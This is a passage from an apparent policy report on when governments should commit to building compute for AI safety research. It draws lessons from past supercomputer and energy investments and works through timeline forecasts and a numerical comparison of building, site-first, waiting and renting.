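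The timing was also lucky. K had shut down eight months before Fugaku's early opening, so RIKEN would have had neither machine if the pandemic had begun in the autumn of 2019. Britain's 13-month gap between national supercomputers creates the same risk. Nobody can quickly replace the missing capacity if an emergency occurs during such a gap, though the gap looks acceptable in a budget because an emergency in any given year is unlikely.

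Flexible hardware still has limits. Fugaku reached about half an exaFLOPS on Arm processors and has no GPUs. Researchers have trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on it, but a GPU machine is much better suited to that work, and RIKEN's next flagship computer will include Nvidia GPUs. Rules can restrict use as much as hardware does. Coveney and Highfield complain that British policymakers limited simulation researchers' access to Isambard-AI, although its chips would have suited their work.

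### Aurora: the right to change the design

In 2014, three American national laboratories jointly sought new supercomputers and chose two designs. Oak Ridge and Livermore would get machines with IBM processors and Nvidia GPUs, while Argonne would get one from Intel and the supercomputer maker Cray. *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer* (Coghlan, 2019), written by the project's director, gives the history of the Argonne machine. Under the 2015 contract, Argonne would get 180 petaFLOPS (0.18 exaFLOPS) in 2018 from a machine built on a future Intel chip called Knights Hill.

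Intel's Knights Hill chip was late, and in 2017 the Energy Department told Argonne to give up the 2018 machine and aim for an exascale one in 2021. Intel soon dropped the chip altogether. According to the *Meeting Minutes* (2017) of ASCAC, an advisory committee, the department already wanted exascale computing two years sooner than planned, and the extra money was conditional on a machine arriving by 2021. VentureBeat attributes the change to China's plan to have an exascale computer by 2020. The chip's failure and China's plan both favoured a new design, so this case cannot show what the department would have done if it had faced only one of them.

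Reviews and negotiations lasted until 2019, when the parties finished changing the contract. Argonne used the time to add tests of data analysis and machine learning to the requirements. Intel then had manufacturing problems with the new chips too. A department official spoke of looking at "different options", Data Center Dynamics reported, but the department stayed with Intel. Researchers got access in January 2025, according to *Aurora's First Year*, published by ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs the machine.

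The prices below come from The Next Platform, a trade publication, and the number of GPUs from Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*.

| | 2015 plan | Machine as built |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Intel Knights Hill processors | 63,744 Intel GPUs, with 21,248 general-purpose processors |
| Peak speed | 0.18 exaFLOPS | About 2 exaFLOPS |
| Contract price | $200 million | $500 million |
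| Date | Delivery in 2018 | Open to researchers in January 2025 |

The first design cost about $1.1 billion per exaFLOPS of peak speed and the second about $250 million, so a six-year delay cut the price of computation by nearly 80 percent. Performance per dollar improved by about 28 percent a year, well below the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured for AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

For research that could wait, replacing the original machine with a later, faster one was an excellent trade. If the original had arrived at the end of 2018 and run for five years, it would have supplied 0.9 exaFLOPS-years of computing at its peak speed. The new one can supply as much in five and a half months. By the summer of 2025, it could have matched the cancelled design's lifetime output, assuming that researchers kept both equally busy.

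The result reverses for research with a deadline. A project that needed findings by 2022 would have had three or four years on the original machine and none on the new one, however fast it was. Edinburgh and Aurora served science that mostly keeps its value for years, so their delays seem far less harmful than the same delays would be in safety testing.

But the department could not have had the original machine in 2018, because Intel could not supply the chip. Its realistic choices were a different supplier, a smaller system or a long wait. The long wait was tolerable because the department had not relied on one design. Oak Ridge was already receiving Summit, its IBM and Nvidia machine, in September 2017 and planned to start early science on it in June 2018. Argonne also had Theta, a small Intel system that arrived ahead of schedule in 2016 to bridge the gap between its old machine and Aurora.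 A government that orders one large cluster for safety research from one supplier would have no such protection against a delay.

The government may have recovered some of the money through the contract. Intel recorded a $300 million charge in 2021 for the subsidiary that held the Aurora contract. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* interprets the charge as a penalty for late delivery, and The Next Platform speculates that Argonne paid only $200 million in the end. Intel never explained the charge clearly, so the final price is uncertain. Even a full refund would not have given researchers back the years of computing they lost to the delay. For work with a deadline, a government should value a supplier's promise of replacement capacity above a promise of compensation.

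The right to change the design was valuable mainly because AI had changed what scientists wanted from a supercomputer. The 2015 design would have been poor for training neural networks, whereas Allen and colleagues describe the finished machine as built for simulation, data science and machine learning together. A buyer can keep this right more cheaply than Argonne did by writing a contract that specifies performance on a set of tests and leaves the choice of chip until shortly before delivery, when the supplier knows what it can make. Safety researchers would have to decide in advance which tests matter, such as how many copies of a large open-weight model the machine can run at once.

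### How much weight the cases can bear

Four cases are too few to show how often public computing projects fail, especially when they are well known because something dramatic happened to them. The National Audit Office looked at a less selective sample of 24 British research infrastructure projects under way in December 2025, most of which were not computing projects. The teams running 14 of them expected to achieve their goals and reported no major problems. But the teams were grading their own projects, and the auditors found that some early business cases had seriously underestimated the difficulties, so the share actually on track may be lower.

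One of the failures in that sample was an upgrade to a research aircraft. UKRI approved it in 2021, based on a business case that rated the project "very low risk" before anyone had finished detailed feasibility studies. In February 2026 UKRI decided to retire the aircraft, after the project had spent £46 million of its £49 million budget. UKRI hopes to use about 81 percent of the new instruments on land or at sea. Edinburgh lost 4 percent of a budget by stopping early, whereas the aircraft project had spent 94 percent before it stopped. These percentages don't establish whether stopping was right, but they show how much the value of stopping a project depends on when a government does it.

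It is also hard to know how much delay the cancellation caused, because the original project might have opened late too. The Edinburgh machine is between two and three years behind its original date. But ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed more testing than expected. If the first exascale project had slipped as much, it would have opened around the end of 2026, and the cancellation and slow restart would account for little more than a year of the delay.

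Rivalry mattered in several of these decisions, but it was mostly about prestige and industrial strength. The United States missed its 2021 target for Aurora, at Argonne, by more than three years. The delay did no irreversible harm, and scientists still had Summit and, from 2022, Frontier, an exascale machine at Oak Ridge. The consequences could be worse if a safety programme missed the release of a dangerous model. Fugaku's work on masks in 2020 is the closest example to safety work with a deadline, because the advice was most useful in the first months of the pandemic. But it is only one example, and the machine happened to be nearly ready.

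Bernanke's rule for when to wait depends on the probability that news will soon make a commitment look like a mistake. These cases can't be used to estimate that probability, but they suggest what the news might be, since a supplier abandoned its chip, a research field changed its methods and a new government found no money in the budget. To estimate the chance that a project runs into serious trouble of any kind, officials would do better to start with ten out of 24 than with the history of four famous machines, though they would need to adjust that figure for a technology that changes much faster than aircraft or laboratories.

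## What past state energy investments show

Governments have made large, uncertain commitments in energy for longer than in computing. Power stations and fuel plants take years to build, and demand or prices can change before they open. Three American projects lost most of their value this way in the 1980s. Two other early investments, the American oil reserve and German support for solar power, gave governments something they could not have gained by waiting.

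### Five reactors in Washington State

By the late 1960s, the US Pacific Northwest was running out of good sites for dams. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the region's hydroelectric power, planned a series of coal and nuclear plants with local utilities. By 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of the state's public utilities, had agreed to build five reactors.

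The planners expected electricity use to keep growing by 7 percent a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) gives the actual rate as 4 percent, and by then forecasters expected only 2 percent a year until 2000. Such errors grow with the lead time. A planner who expects 7 percent growth and gets 4 will overestimate demand by about 6 percent after two years and by a third after ten. *Financial History* (2022) reports that one regional forecast for 1981–82 was more than 4,000 megawatts too high, which exceeds the 2,500 megawatts that the last two reactors together would have supplied.

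The regional forecast looked better supported than it was. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, says Bonneville made forecasts for many small utilities, which passed them to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. Some of the apparent agreement therefore came from Bonneville's own forecasts. Officials who ask researchers how much compute they will need could also mistake the answers for independent support if the researchers base them on the government's own projections.

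The reactors also reduced the demand they were supposed to meet. As their costs rose, Bonneville quadrupled its wholesale price between 1979 and 1983, and customers used less electricity than planners had assumed. A supercomputer could lose users in the same way if it had to cover its costs from fees, but not if its computing time were free.

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council gives the following figures for the five plants.

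| Plant | First estimate | Later estimate or final cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | Stopped in 1982, 65% complete |
| 2 | $465 million | $3.2 billion | Opened in 1984 and still running |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | Stopped in 1983, 76% complete |
| 4 | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | Abandoned in 1982 |
| 5 | $1.3 billion | $6.2 billion | Abandoned in 1982 |

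Some evidence against Plants 4 and 5 was available before the utilities committed to them. Seattle had paid for an independent study of its future electricity demand to settle a lawsuit by an environmental group. The study found that saving energy would reduce the need for new plants and that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive. In July 1976, the city council turned down a 10 percent share of the two reactors. That month, 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for the reactors whether or not they ever produced power. An engineering firm had just told Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it with new reactors, but Bonneville held the report back until October.

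A month after the utilities signed, the estimated cost of the two plants rose by $540 million, or 23 percent. Waiting a few months would have been very valuable, and the most useful information cost no more than a consultant's report.

The Supply System borrowed to build the plants and then borrowed more to pay the interest. By 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it raised for Plants 4 and 5 went to interest. State courts then ruled that the utilities did not have to pay, and in August 1983 the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The SEC (1988), which regulates American financial markets, called this the largest default of publicly issued securities in the country's history. Bonneville had guaranteed the debt for the other three plants, two of which were never finished, and will be paying it off until 2044. In 2020 it paid $87 million for the two unfinished reactors.

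Building in stages would have helped a great deal. Plants 4 and 5 were copies of Plants 1 and 3, and the Supply System began them before finishing either original. By the time it had completed one reactor, it would have known what the next would cost and seen that demand was slowing.

The region later changed how it planned. The Northwest Power Planning Council (1991) recommended power sources with short lead times that utilities could add in small amounts. Under a related plan, the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) would hold options on new plants. *Payment of Preconstruction and Investigation Expenses to Sponsors* (1992) lists the expenses BPA would pay before construction, including licences, environmental studies, rights to buy land, and engineering design, but not equipment. For compute, the equivalent of such an option is a site with power but no chips.

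### Clinch River and the cost still to come

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. The extra fuel is valuable only if uranium is scarce. Around 1970, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000 and to run short of affordable uranium. The actual number in 2000 was 103, according to Sokolski's *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019).

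Congress authorised a demonstration breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1970. Its estimated cost was $699 million in 1972 and more than $1.7 billion two years later, after engineers had produced more detailed designs. By 1983 the estimate was over $4 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983).

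A 1975 article in the magazine Environment argued that breeder reactors could not compete commercially until after 2010, so the government could postpone the programme substantially without risking an energy shortage. Delay would have done almost no harm, because the reactor would have no commercial use for decades. Congress nevertheless funded the project for another eight years.

The estimated cost of finishing the Clinch River reactor rose even as the project spent more money. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, reported that the project had spent about $1 billion by the end of 1980 and needed another $2.2 billion. By September 1983 it had spent nearly $1.7 billion and needed another $2.5 billion. By contrast, when Japan reconsidered its K supercomputer in 2009, past spending had reduced the amount left to pay, which made finishing the machine look like a better investment. Officials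 who argue for finishing a project because of its low remaining cost should therefore ask for a new estimate of that cost and not just subtract past spending from the original budget.

In 1983 the project's supporters proposed that private investors put up $825 million of the remaining cost. The Congressional Budget Office found that the investors would take almost no risk, since the government would guarantee their returns and pay for all overruns. Shareholders would earn about 37 percent a year after tax. The plan would have reduced federal spending during construction but cost the government almost $250 million more in present value. A public compute programme with private partners could have the same problem if ministers want to keep the cost of a machine out of the current year's budget.

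The Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, and the project ended. Sokolski, who worked against it as a Senate aide, thinks politics mattered more than economics, because conservatives who had always supported nuclear projects joined environmentalists in opposing this one.

GAO made the best argument for building a breeder reactor. It said in 1981 that the country needed to build and run one, though not necessarily this reactor, if Congress wanted to keep nuclear power as a long-term choice. Small experiments would have preserved some of the knowledge needed to build and run a breeder, for much less money, while the government watched the price of uranium.

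### Synthetic fuels

The Iranian revolution of 1979 caused the second oil shock in six years. Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement* reports that President Carter responded by proposing an $88 billion corporation to support substitutes for imported oil. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, with almost $20 billion available immediately. The corporation was meant to help private companies make oil and gas from coal and shale, mainly by guaranteeing their loans and prices.

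Congress set a target of 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. *The Death of Synfuels*, an article in *Resources* by the energy economist Hans Landsberg, explains why this was unrealistic. A plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one. Reaching the first target would have meant building ten within seven years using untested technology, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion.

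The price of oil was above $35 a barrel in 1980, began to fall in 1982, and dropped below $10 at one point in 1986. Companies abandoned their projects. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984, and the corporation closed on 18 April 1986, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*.

The government lost far less than it had set aside. In *A New Technology Policy for the United States*, Weidenbaum (1993), who opposes subsidies for commercial technology, puts the waste at $3 billion. Many people criticised the corporation for being slow to sign contracts, but the delay protected most of the money when oil prices fell.

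The type of contract also affected how much the government could lose if a plant failed. Under a price guarantee, the government tops up what a company earns from each unit it sells, so the government pays nothing if the plant never works. The corporation gave a price guarantee worth up to $120 million to Cool Water, a Californian plant that successfully turned coal into gas for generating electricity. Under a loan guarantee, the government has to repay the lender if the company fails. GAO reported that the Great Plains gas plant in North Dakota had borrowed $1.54 billion on a guarantee from the Energy Department, and that its owners had put in about $537 million. The owners withdrew in 1985, leaving the department to run the plant.

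In 1988 it sold the plant for $85 million and a share of future profits. The initial payment was about 4 percent of what the owners and lenders had put in. The plant's resale value was tiny even though it went on producing gas for decades.

A government buying compute can choose between similar contracts. If it agrees to pay a cloud company for each GPU-hour delivered, it loses little money when the data centre opens late. If it guarantees the company's loan, it may end up owning the data centre. Neither contract protects the government if the data centre works but researchers don't need it, unless the government pays only for the hours they use.

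Resources argues that Congress should have made learning the main goal and that the production target only distorted the effort. One plant of each promising type would have shown whether the technology worked, and by the time the results came in, it would have been clear that oil was cheap. Britain's goal of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 is also a production target. A goal based on what researchers should be able to do, such as testing every major open-weight model within two weeks of its release, would be easier to revise as hardware and methods change.

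Cheap oil benefited the country as a whole. A synthetic fuel plant is a kind of insurance, valuable mainly when oil is scarce, so low oil prices alone do not show that the money was wasted. The stronger criticism is that the United States already had a cheaper form of insurance.

### Oil held for an emergency

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, two years after Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. The government keeps crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico. It has spent about $26 billion on the reserve, including roughly $5 billion on the site and equipment. The caverns hold about 700 million barrels when full, and the pumps can deliver up to 4.4 million barrels a day, almost nine times the synthetic fuel target for 1987. Ten synthetic fuel plants would have needed almost four years to produce as much oil as the full reserve holds. Unlike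 a reserve, the plants could have kept producing after that, but most emergencies last less than four years.

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve was most useful after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government sold 180 million barrels, more than any new oil field could have supplied within weeks. The average sale price was about $95 a barrel, more than three times the average the government had paid, before adjusting for inflation. The US Treasury estimated that these sales, combined with those of allied countries, lowered the price of petrol by 17 to 42 cents a gallon.

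Owning the oil did not ensure that the government would release it in time. When the Iranian revolution cut supplies in early 1979, the government had filled some of the caverns but had not finished the equipment for pumping the oil out. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the price of oil roughly doubled by October. The government held a small test sale that autumn but did not order an emergency release until the air war began the following January, after the period of highest prices had passed.

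A government that wants compute for an AI emergency faces the same two risks. A yearly drill would show whether it had the staff, the access to models and the authority to interrupt other users.

For compute, a government should reserve the right to take over busy machines, as British officials already can with AIRR, rather than store chips as it stores oil. A barrel of oil is as useful after ten years as on the day the government bought it, but a chip loses value even when idle. At October 2026 rental prices, keeping a tenth of Isambard-AI idle all year would waste computing time worth about £10 million. Letting other scientists use those chips and taking them back for one month would cost about £0.8 million in interrupted work, if the lost computing time is valued at the market price.

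### Why governments start too large and stop too late

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines how political incentives affect decisions to start, continue and stop government programmes to develop commercial technology. It studies six American cases: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" means public spending that politicians direct to their own districts.

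In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen told the journalist Michaud that only the satellites, of the six programmes, had clearly been worth their cost. She considered four of the others failures because the government did not change them when it learned that they would not work. She did not fault them for making no money, since a government funds such programmes to find out whether something will work.

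Large projects are harder to cancel. Cohen explained that people who run small science projects know their funding may not last, so they try to make a project too big to cancel. Contractors on the Clinch River reactor worked all over the country, so many members of Congress had jobs to defend. Sokolski adds that a majority of the House had received public works for their districts in exchange for supporting the reactor. Politicians can still abandon a project that large, but few want to.

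This weakens the case for starting early with a plan to stop if necessary. In the earlier example of a machine that takes two years to build, starting at once was worth £60 million on average because the government stopped after bad news and lost only the first £20 million. If there is an even chance that it would finish the machine despite bad news, starting at once is worth only £40 million. If it would certainly finish, starting at once is worth £20 million, the same as paying everything at the beginning. Officials who propose a staged project should therefore say who will decide whether to continue, what evidence would make them stop, and how many jobs will depend on the project when they decide.

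Large projects can also take money from the research that justified them. Cohen said the government cut breeder research to keep building the Clinch River reactor and took money from space science to cover cost overruns on the space shuttle. The same could happen to safety research if one budget pays for both a supercomputer and the people who use it. Cohen suggested separating science from technology development because governments make their sharpest trade-offs within a single budget. For compute, that would mean protecting researchers' salaries and small grants from the supercomputer's costs.

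The Cato Institute, which opposes such subsidies, also argues that supporters of a programme may not want to allow many failures, because opponents will use each one as evidence against the whole programme. A compute programme under that pressure would favour projects sure to produce a result, even though safety researchers learn a lot from methods that fail.

Six programmes from one country are a small sample. The political incentives could be weaker for compute, because a GPU cluster employs few people once it is running and has fewer suppliers than a reactor. It may also take less than one parliamentary term to build, so the politicians who start it are more likely to face questions about the result.

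The study also shows how much a verdict on a programme depends on when it is made. In 1991 Cohen called the solar programme a technical success that had not led to a large industry. Solar cells have since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity in the world. Cohen noted that funding for alternative energy "dropped like a rock" after the price of oil fell. American politicians kept paying for a reactor that nobody needed and cut support for a technology that later proved extremely valuable. They were responding to the size of each project's constituency and to the oil price at the time, neither of which was a good guide to a project's long-term value.

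### When early buying lowers the price

The price of solar panels depended on how many had already been sold, because manufacturers improved their methods and built larger factories as sales grew. Economists call this learning by doing. Over several decades, the price has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time cumulative production doubled. The earlier calculations assumed instead that the price of hardware fell at the same rate whatever the government did.

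If every buyer waits for a lower price, production stops growing and the price stays high. Each government can gain by waiting only if others don't. This is the opposite of a typical race, where a rival's action makes waiting more harmful. Someone has to go first and pay a high price, and later buyers get most of the benefit.

A German law passed in 2000 let anyone who installed solar panels sell the electricity at a guaranteed price for 20 years. That price started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, and was lower for each year's new installations. By 2010 Germans were installing over 7 gigawatts a year, more than 40 percent of new solar capacity worldwide. Panels cost about $4 per watt in 2008 and less than $1 by the end of 2012.

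Other countries also helped make solar panels cheaper. Japan had supported solar power before Germany did, Spain and Italy also paid large subsidies, and Chinese companies built most of the new factories. Researchers at MIT attributed about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies around the world that enlarged the market. Prices hardly fell in the years before 2008, because German demand grew faster than the supply of refined silicon. A large buyer can therefore raise a product's price at first, even if it lowers the price later.

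The economic research institute RWI put the net cost to German households and businesses of the solar panels installed by the early 2010s at more than €100 billion. This was a poor way to supply Germany with electricity, since the same money would have bought far more panels five years later. But it may have been an excellent investment if officials also count the benefits to foreigners, because it helped make clean energy cheap for the whole world. Whether to count those benefits also matters for safety research that is published, since other countries can use it too.

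The German government staged its commitment to a degree, by lowering the price it offered to new owners each year. But when panel prices collapsed after 2008, it was slow to lower its offer further, and installations surged at prices it had to honour for 20 years. A compute programme with fixed long-term rates could have the same problem if hardware suddenly became cheaper.

Buying public compute for safety research can hardly affect the price of chips in this way. Even if manufacturers had made only enough AI chips to fill the largest known data centre, Isambard-AI would have added 0.36 percent to cumulative production. At the learning rate of solar panels, that would have lowered the price by about 0.12 percent, and the real effect is much smaller. Chip prices will fall or rise regardless, so a government that waits for lower prices need not worry that it is delaying them.

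Early public spending could lower some other costs, because nobody else is paying to reduce them. An outside tester who wants to run a company's unreleased model needs a facility that the company trusts to keep the model secret. If the world had two such facilities, building two more would double the experience of running them. Nobody knows whether that doubling would cut costs by 20 percent, as it has for solar panels, but engineers would not have to design everything again for the fifth facility. Free software for testing agents or examining the inside of a model would also make later studies cheaper, as would having more people who know how to use it.

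The German case therefore supports spending early on tools, secure facilities and training, even for a government that expects to save money by buying chips later. It also suggests that governments should share the cost, because a country that pays for the first secure testing facility will receive only part of the benefit, and each may prefer to let another go first.

### Help that comes too late

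The Washington reactors and Clinch River show what a government can lose by committing too much. Germany's gas supply shows the risk of committing too little. In 2021 the country got more than half of its imported gas from Russia, mostly by pipeline, and it had no terminal of its own for receiving gas by ship. Companies had considered building one but could not find enough customers while Russian gas was cheap.

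After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia cut and then stopped gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany. In August, European gas prices briefly reached more than ten times their earlier normal level. Germany opened its first terminal for importing liquefied gas that December, which was very fast but still about four months after the peak. To save time, the government chartered a ship that turns liquefied gas back into vapour instead of waiting for a plant to be built on land. It then arranged several more terminals, some of which were largely idle by 2024.

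If a terminal had existed in 2021, it would probably have looked like a waste of money. Only the damage it might prevent, not its expected sales, could have justified it. It would have failed an appraisal that counted only normal years, even though a single bad year could have repaid its cost many times over.

Germany could also act quickly because it could hire an existing ship. Only a few dozen such ships were available worldwide, and a rich country could outbid poorer ones for them. In a GPU shortage, a government would be bidding against AI companies and might lose.

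The late terminal was still useful because people need gas every winter, but a late safety test may not be. A finding that an open-weight model helps people make dangerous weapons can prevent harm if it comes before the developer publishes the weights. After that, nobody can recall the copies, although the finding may still help the police or the makers of later models.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

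A power station can run for 40 years or more, so a two-year delay in opening it equals about 5 percent of its working life. Chips lose their earning power much faster. If rents fall by 18 percent a year, as they did for Nvidia's A100, a chip earns about 47 percent of its first six years' rent in the first two. A cluster that sits idle for those two years because it lacks users, staff or permission to run a model therefore loses almost half of its six-year rent.

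The short life of chips also limits how long a mistake can last. Bonneville will still be paying for the Washington reactors 50 years after it gave up on the two unfinished ones. A government that bought too many GPUs would stop paying for them within about a decade, unless it had borrowed for longer than the chips would last, and it could reconsider its decision after five or six years. But Bonneville was able to keep the two unfinished reactors in storage for more than ten years in case demand recovered. A government could not do the same with an unfinished cluster, because chips that old would be close to worthless.

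Compute is also much easier to reassign than energy plants, because other scientists can use spare GPU-hours. The Great Plains plant can make only gas and a few chemical products, and a reactor in Washington can supply only customers the grid can reach. Synthetic fuel plants had no other use when the price of oil fell.

This protection could be weakest when the government needs it most. When the Northwest had too much electricity, all of its utilities had a surplus at once. If companies' demand for AI collapsed, the rent for spare GPU-hours would collapse too, and a government counting on leasing its idle chips would earn little. Scientists waiting for free hours would still want them, so a public machine would keep much of its usefulness.

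From 1982, energy planners could see clearly from the oil price, which newspapers printed every day, that synthetic fuels were becoming a bad investment. Safety research has no such price, so a government that wants to stop a compute programme at the right time will have to collect its own evidence. For instance, it could record which findings changed a developer's decision and which arrived too late to do so.

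## What AI forecasts imply, with a numerical comparison of four choices

Safety research has no daily market price, as oil does, but a government funding it can consult forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. If the research must be done before then, the government can use those forecasts to estimate how much it would lose by waiting a year.

### Two forecasts, more than ten years apart

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose risk estimates Gan used, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means that an AI company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually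 all tasks before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. Erdil discussed the difference with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in a podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed stock of chips and little new data. If it can, each improvement speeds up the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50 percent likely within three years, while Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

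Other forecasts fall near the early end or in between. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank Institute for Progress, cites a simple model by METR in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

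Part of the gap comes from the choice of milestone. AI could outperform every human researcher years before it automates the whole economy. The earlier milestone probably matters more for safety research, because once AI reaches it, models may change faster than outsiders can study them.

### From a forecast to a cost of delay

If safety research is useful only before powerful AI arrives, and the chance of arrival is the same every year, delay reduces the research's expected value at a yearly rate of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median number of years until arrival. A two-year median gives a rate of about 35 percent, and a 14-year median, like Erdil's, gives about 5 percent. Because the rate applies continuously to the remaining value, a full year's delay at 35 percent loses about 29 percent of the original value.

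A two-year median is a cautious reading of the AI Futures Project's forecast. A 35 percent chance before 2028 corresponds to a median of about 1.8 years, and a 65 percent chance to about nine months. Erdil's two estimates are consistent, since a constant rate with a 14-year median implies a 14 percent chance of arrival within three years.

A government can use these rates in the earlier threshold formula, (r + g) / (r + h), to decide when to commit. Suppose the interest rate r is 4 percent and hardware costs fall at a rate g of 30 percent a year. With Erdil's median, the threshold is 0.34 divided by 0.09, or about 3.8. With the two-year median, it is less than 1, so the government should commit as soon as the benefits exceed the cost.

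However, a government still waiting when AI arrives has not yet spent its money. If that money keeps its full value, the threshold becomes 1 + g / (r + h), which is about 1.8 for the two-year median and 4.4 for the 14-year median. If AI causes a catastrophe, the saved money may be worth very little, and the first formula is the better guide.

| Forecast | Median wait | Cost of delay per year | Threshold if saved money is worthless after arrival | Threshold if it keeps its value |
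|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1.7 years | 41% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| AI Futures Project, cautious reading | 2 years | 35% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, taking 2030 as a median | 4 years | 17% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| METR's model, taking 2032 as a median | 5 years | 14% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Erdil | 14 years | 5% | 3.8 | 4.4 |

If powerful AI arrives early, there is also less time to use the cluster. A cluster that costs 100, lasts five years and opens today would run for an average of 4.4 years before powerful AI arrives under the 14-year median, but only 2.4 years under the two-year median. Using the lower thresholds and ignoring interest on the benefits, the government should commit if each year of research is worth at least 86 in the first case and 42 in the second.

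The difference almost disappears for a machine that takes two years to build. The average useful time falls to 4.0 years under the long forecast and 1.2 years under the short one, so the research has to be worth about 95 or 84 a year, respectively. A short forecast is therefore a strong reason to provide compute that researchers can use soon, but only a weak reason to start a slow construction project.

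### How far to trust the forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts faster than a government can build computing capacity. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. The large revision followed less than three months later.

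The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance. But METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Fist and colleagues add that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in what AI could do.

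These forecasters have also expected progress too soon. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, included many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on those measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Erdil also seems to have revised an earlier forecast, defended in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that it would take roughly 30 more years until AI could do all remote work.

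An official who finds both sides equally credible should average their probabilities, not their dates. Averaging the median dates of two and 14 years would give a median of eight years, which implies an 8 percent chance of arrival in the first year. Averaging the probabilities gives 17 percent, because most of the near-term danger comes from the possibility that the shorter forecast is right.

Only waiting for a year would do little to show whether the short forecast is right. If powerful AI had not arrived by then, the official's confidence in that forecast should fall only from 50 to about 43 percent. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be much more informative, and companies hold most of that data.

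### Four ways to spend the same money

This example compares specific choices using invented numbers, which officials can replace. A cluster costs 100, with 30 for the site and 70 for the chips. There is a 50 percent chance that the cluster will be needed, in which case research on it is worth 300. Otherwise the research is worth nothing. After a year, the government learns whether the cluster is needed, and the price of the chips has fallen by 30 percent, to 49. The example ignores interest.

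**Build now.** The government pays 100. If the need is real, it gets research worth 300. If not, it recovers 40 by selling the cluster or finding another use for it. The average gain is 70.

In the **site-first** option, the government pays 30 for a site with power and decides whether to buy chips a year later. After good news, it buys the chips for 49, but the delay has reduced the value of the research by a fifth, to 240. After bad news, it recovers 15 from the site. The average gain after costs is 73.

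**Wait.** The government spends nothing for a year. After good news, it pays 79 for the site and chips, but the delay means it gets only half the value, 150. After bad news, it loses nothing. The average gain is 35.5.

**Rent.** Based on the earlier figures for Isambard-AI, a year's rent at October 2026 prices is about 36 percent of the cost of buying the machine. About 6 points of that cover electricity and staff. Owners pay for these too, but the figures for the other choices exclude them, so the comparison uses a rent of 30 a year. The government rents for one year while it waits for the news. If the need is real, it orders its own cluster for 79 and rents for a second year until that cluster opens, so researchers lose no time. The average gain is 65.5.

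| Choice | Gain if the need is real | Gain if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 200 | −60 | 70 |
| Site first | 161 | −15 | 73 |
| Wait | 71 | 0 | 35.5 |
| Rent | 161 | −30 | 65.5 |

Three of the four averages are within eight points of each other, a gap much smaller than the likely error in any of the inputs, so the example cannot show that preparing a site is better than building. It does show that waiting is much worse, because waiting loses half the research value to save at most 60.

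### What would change the ranking

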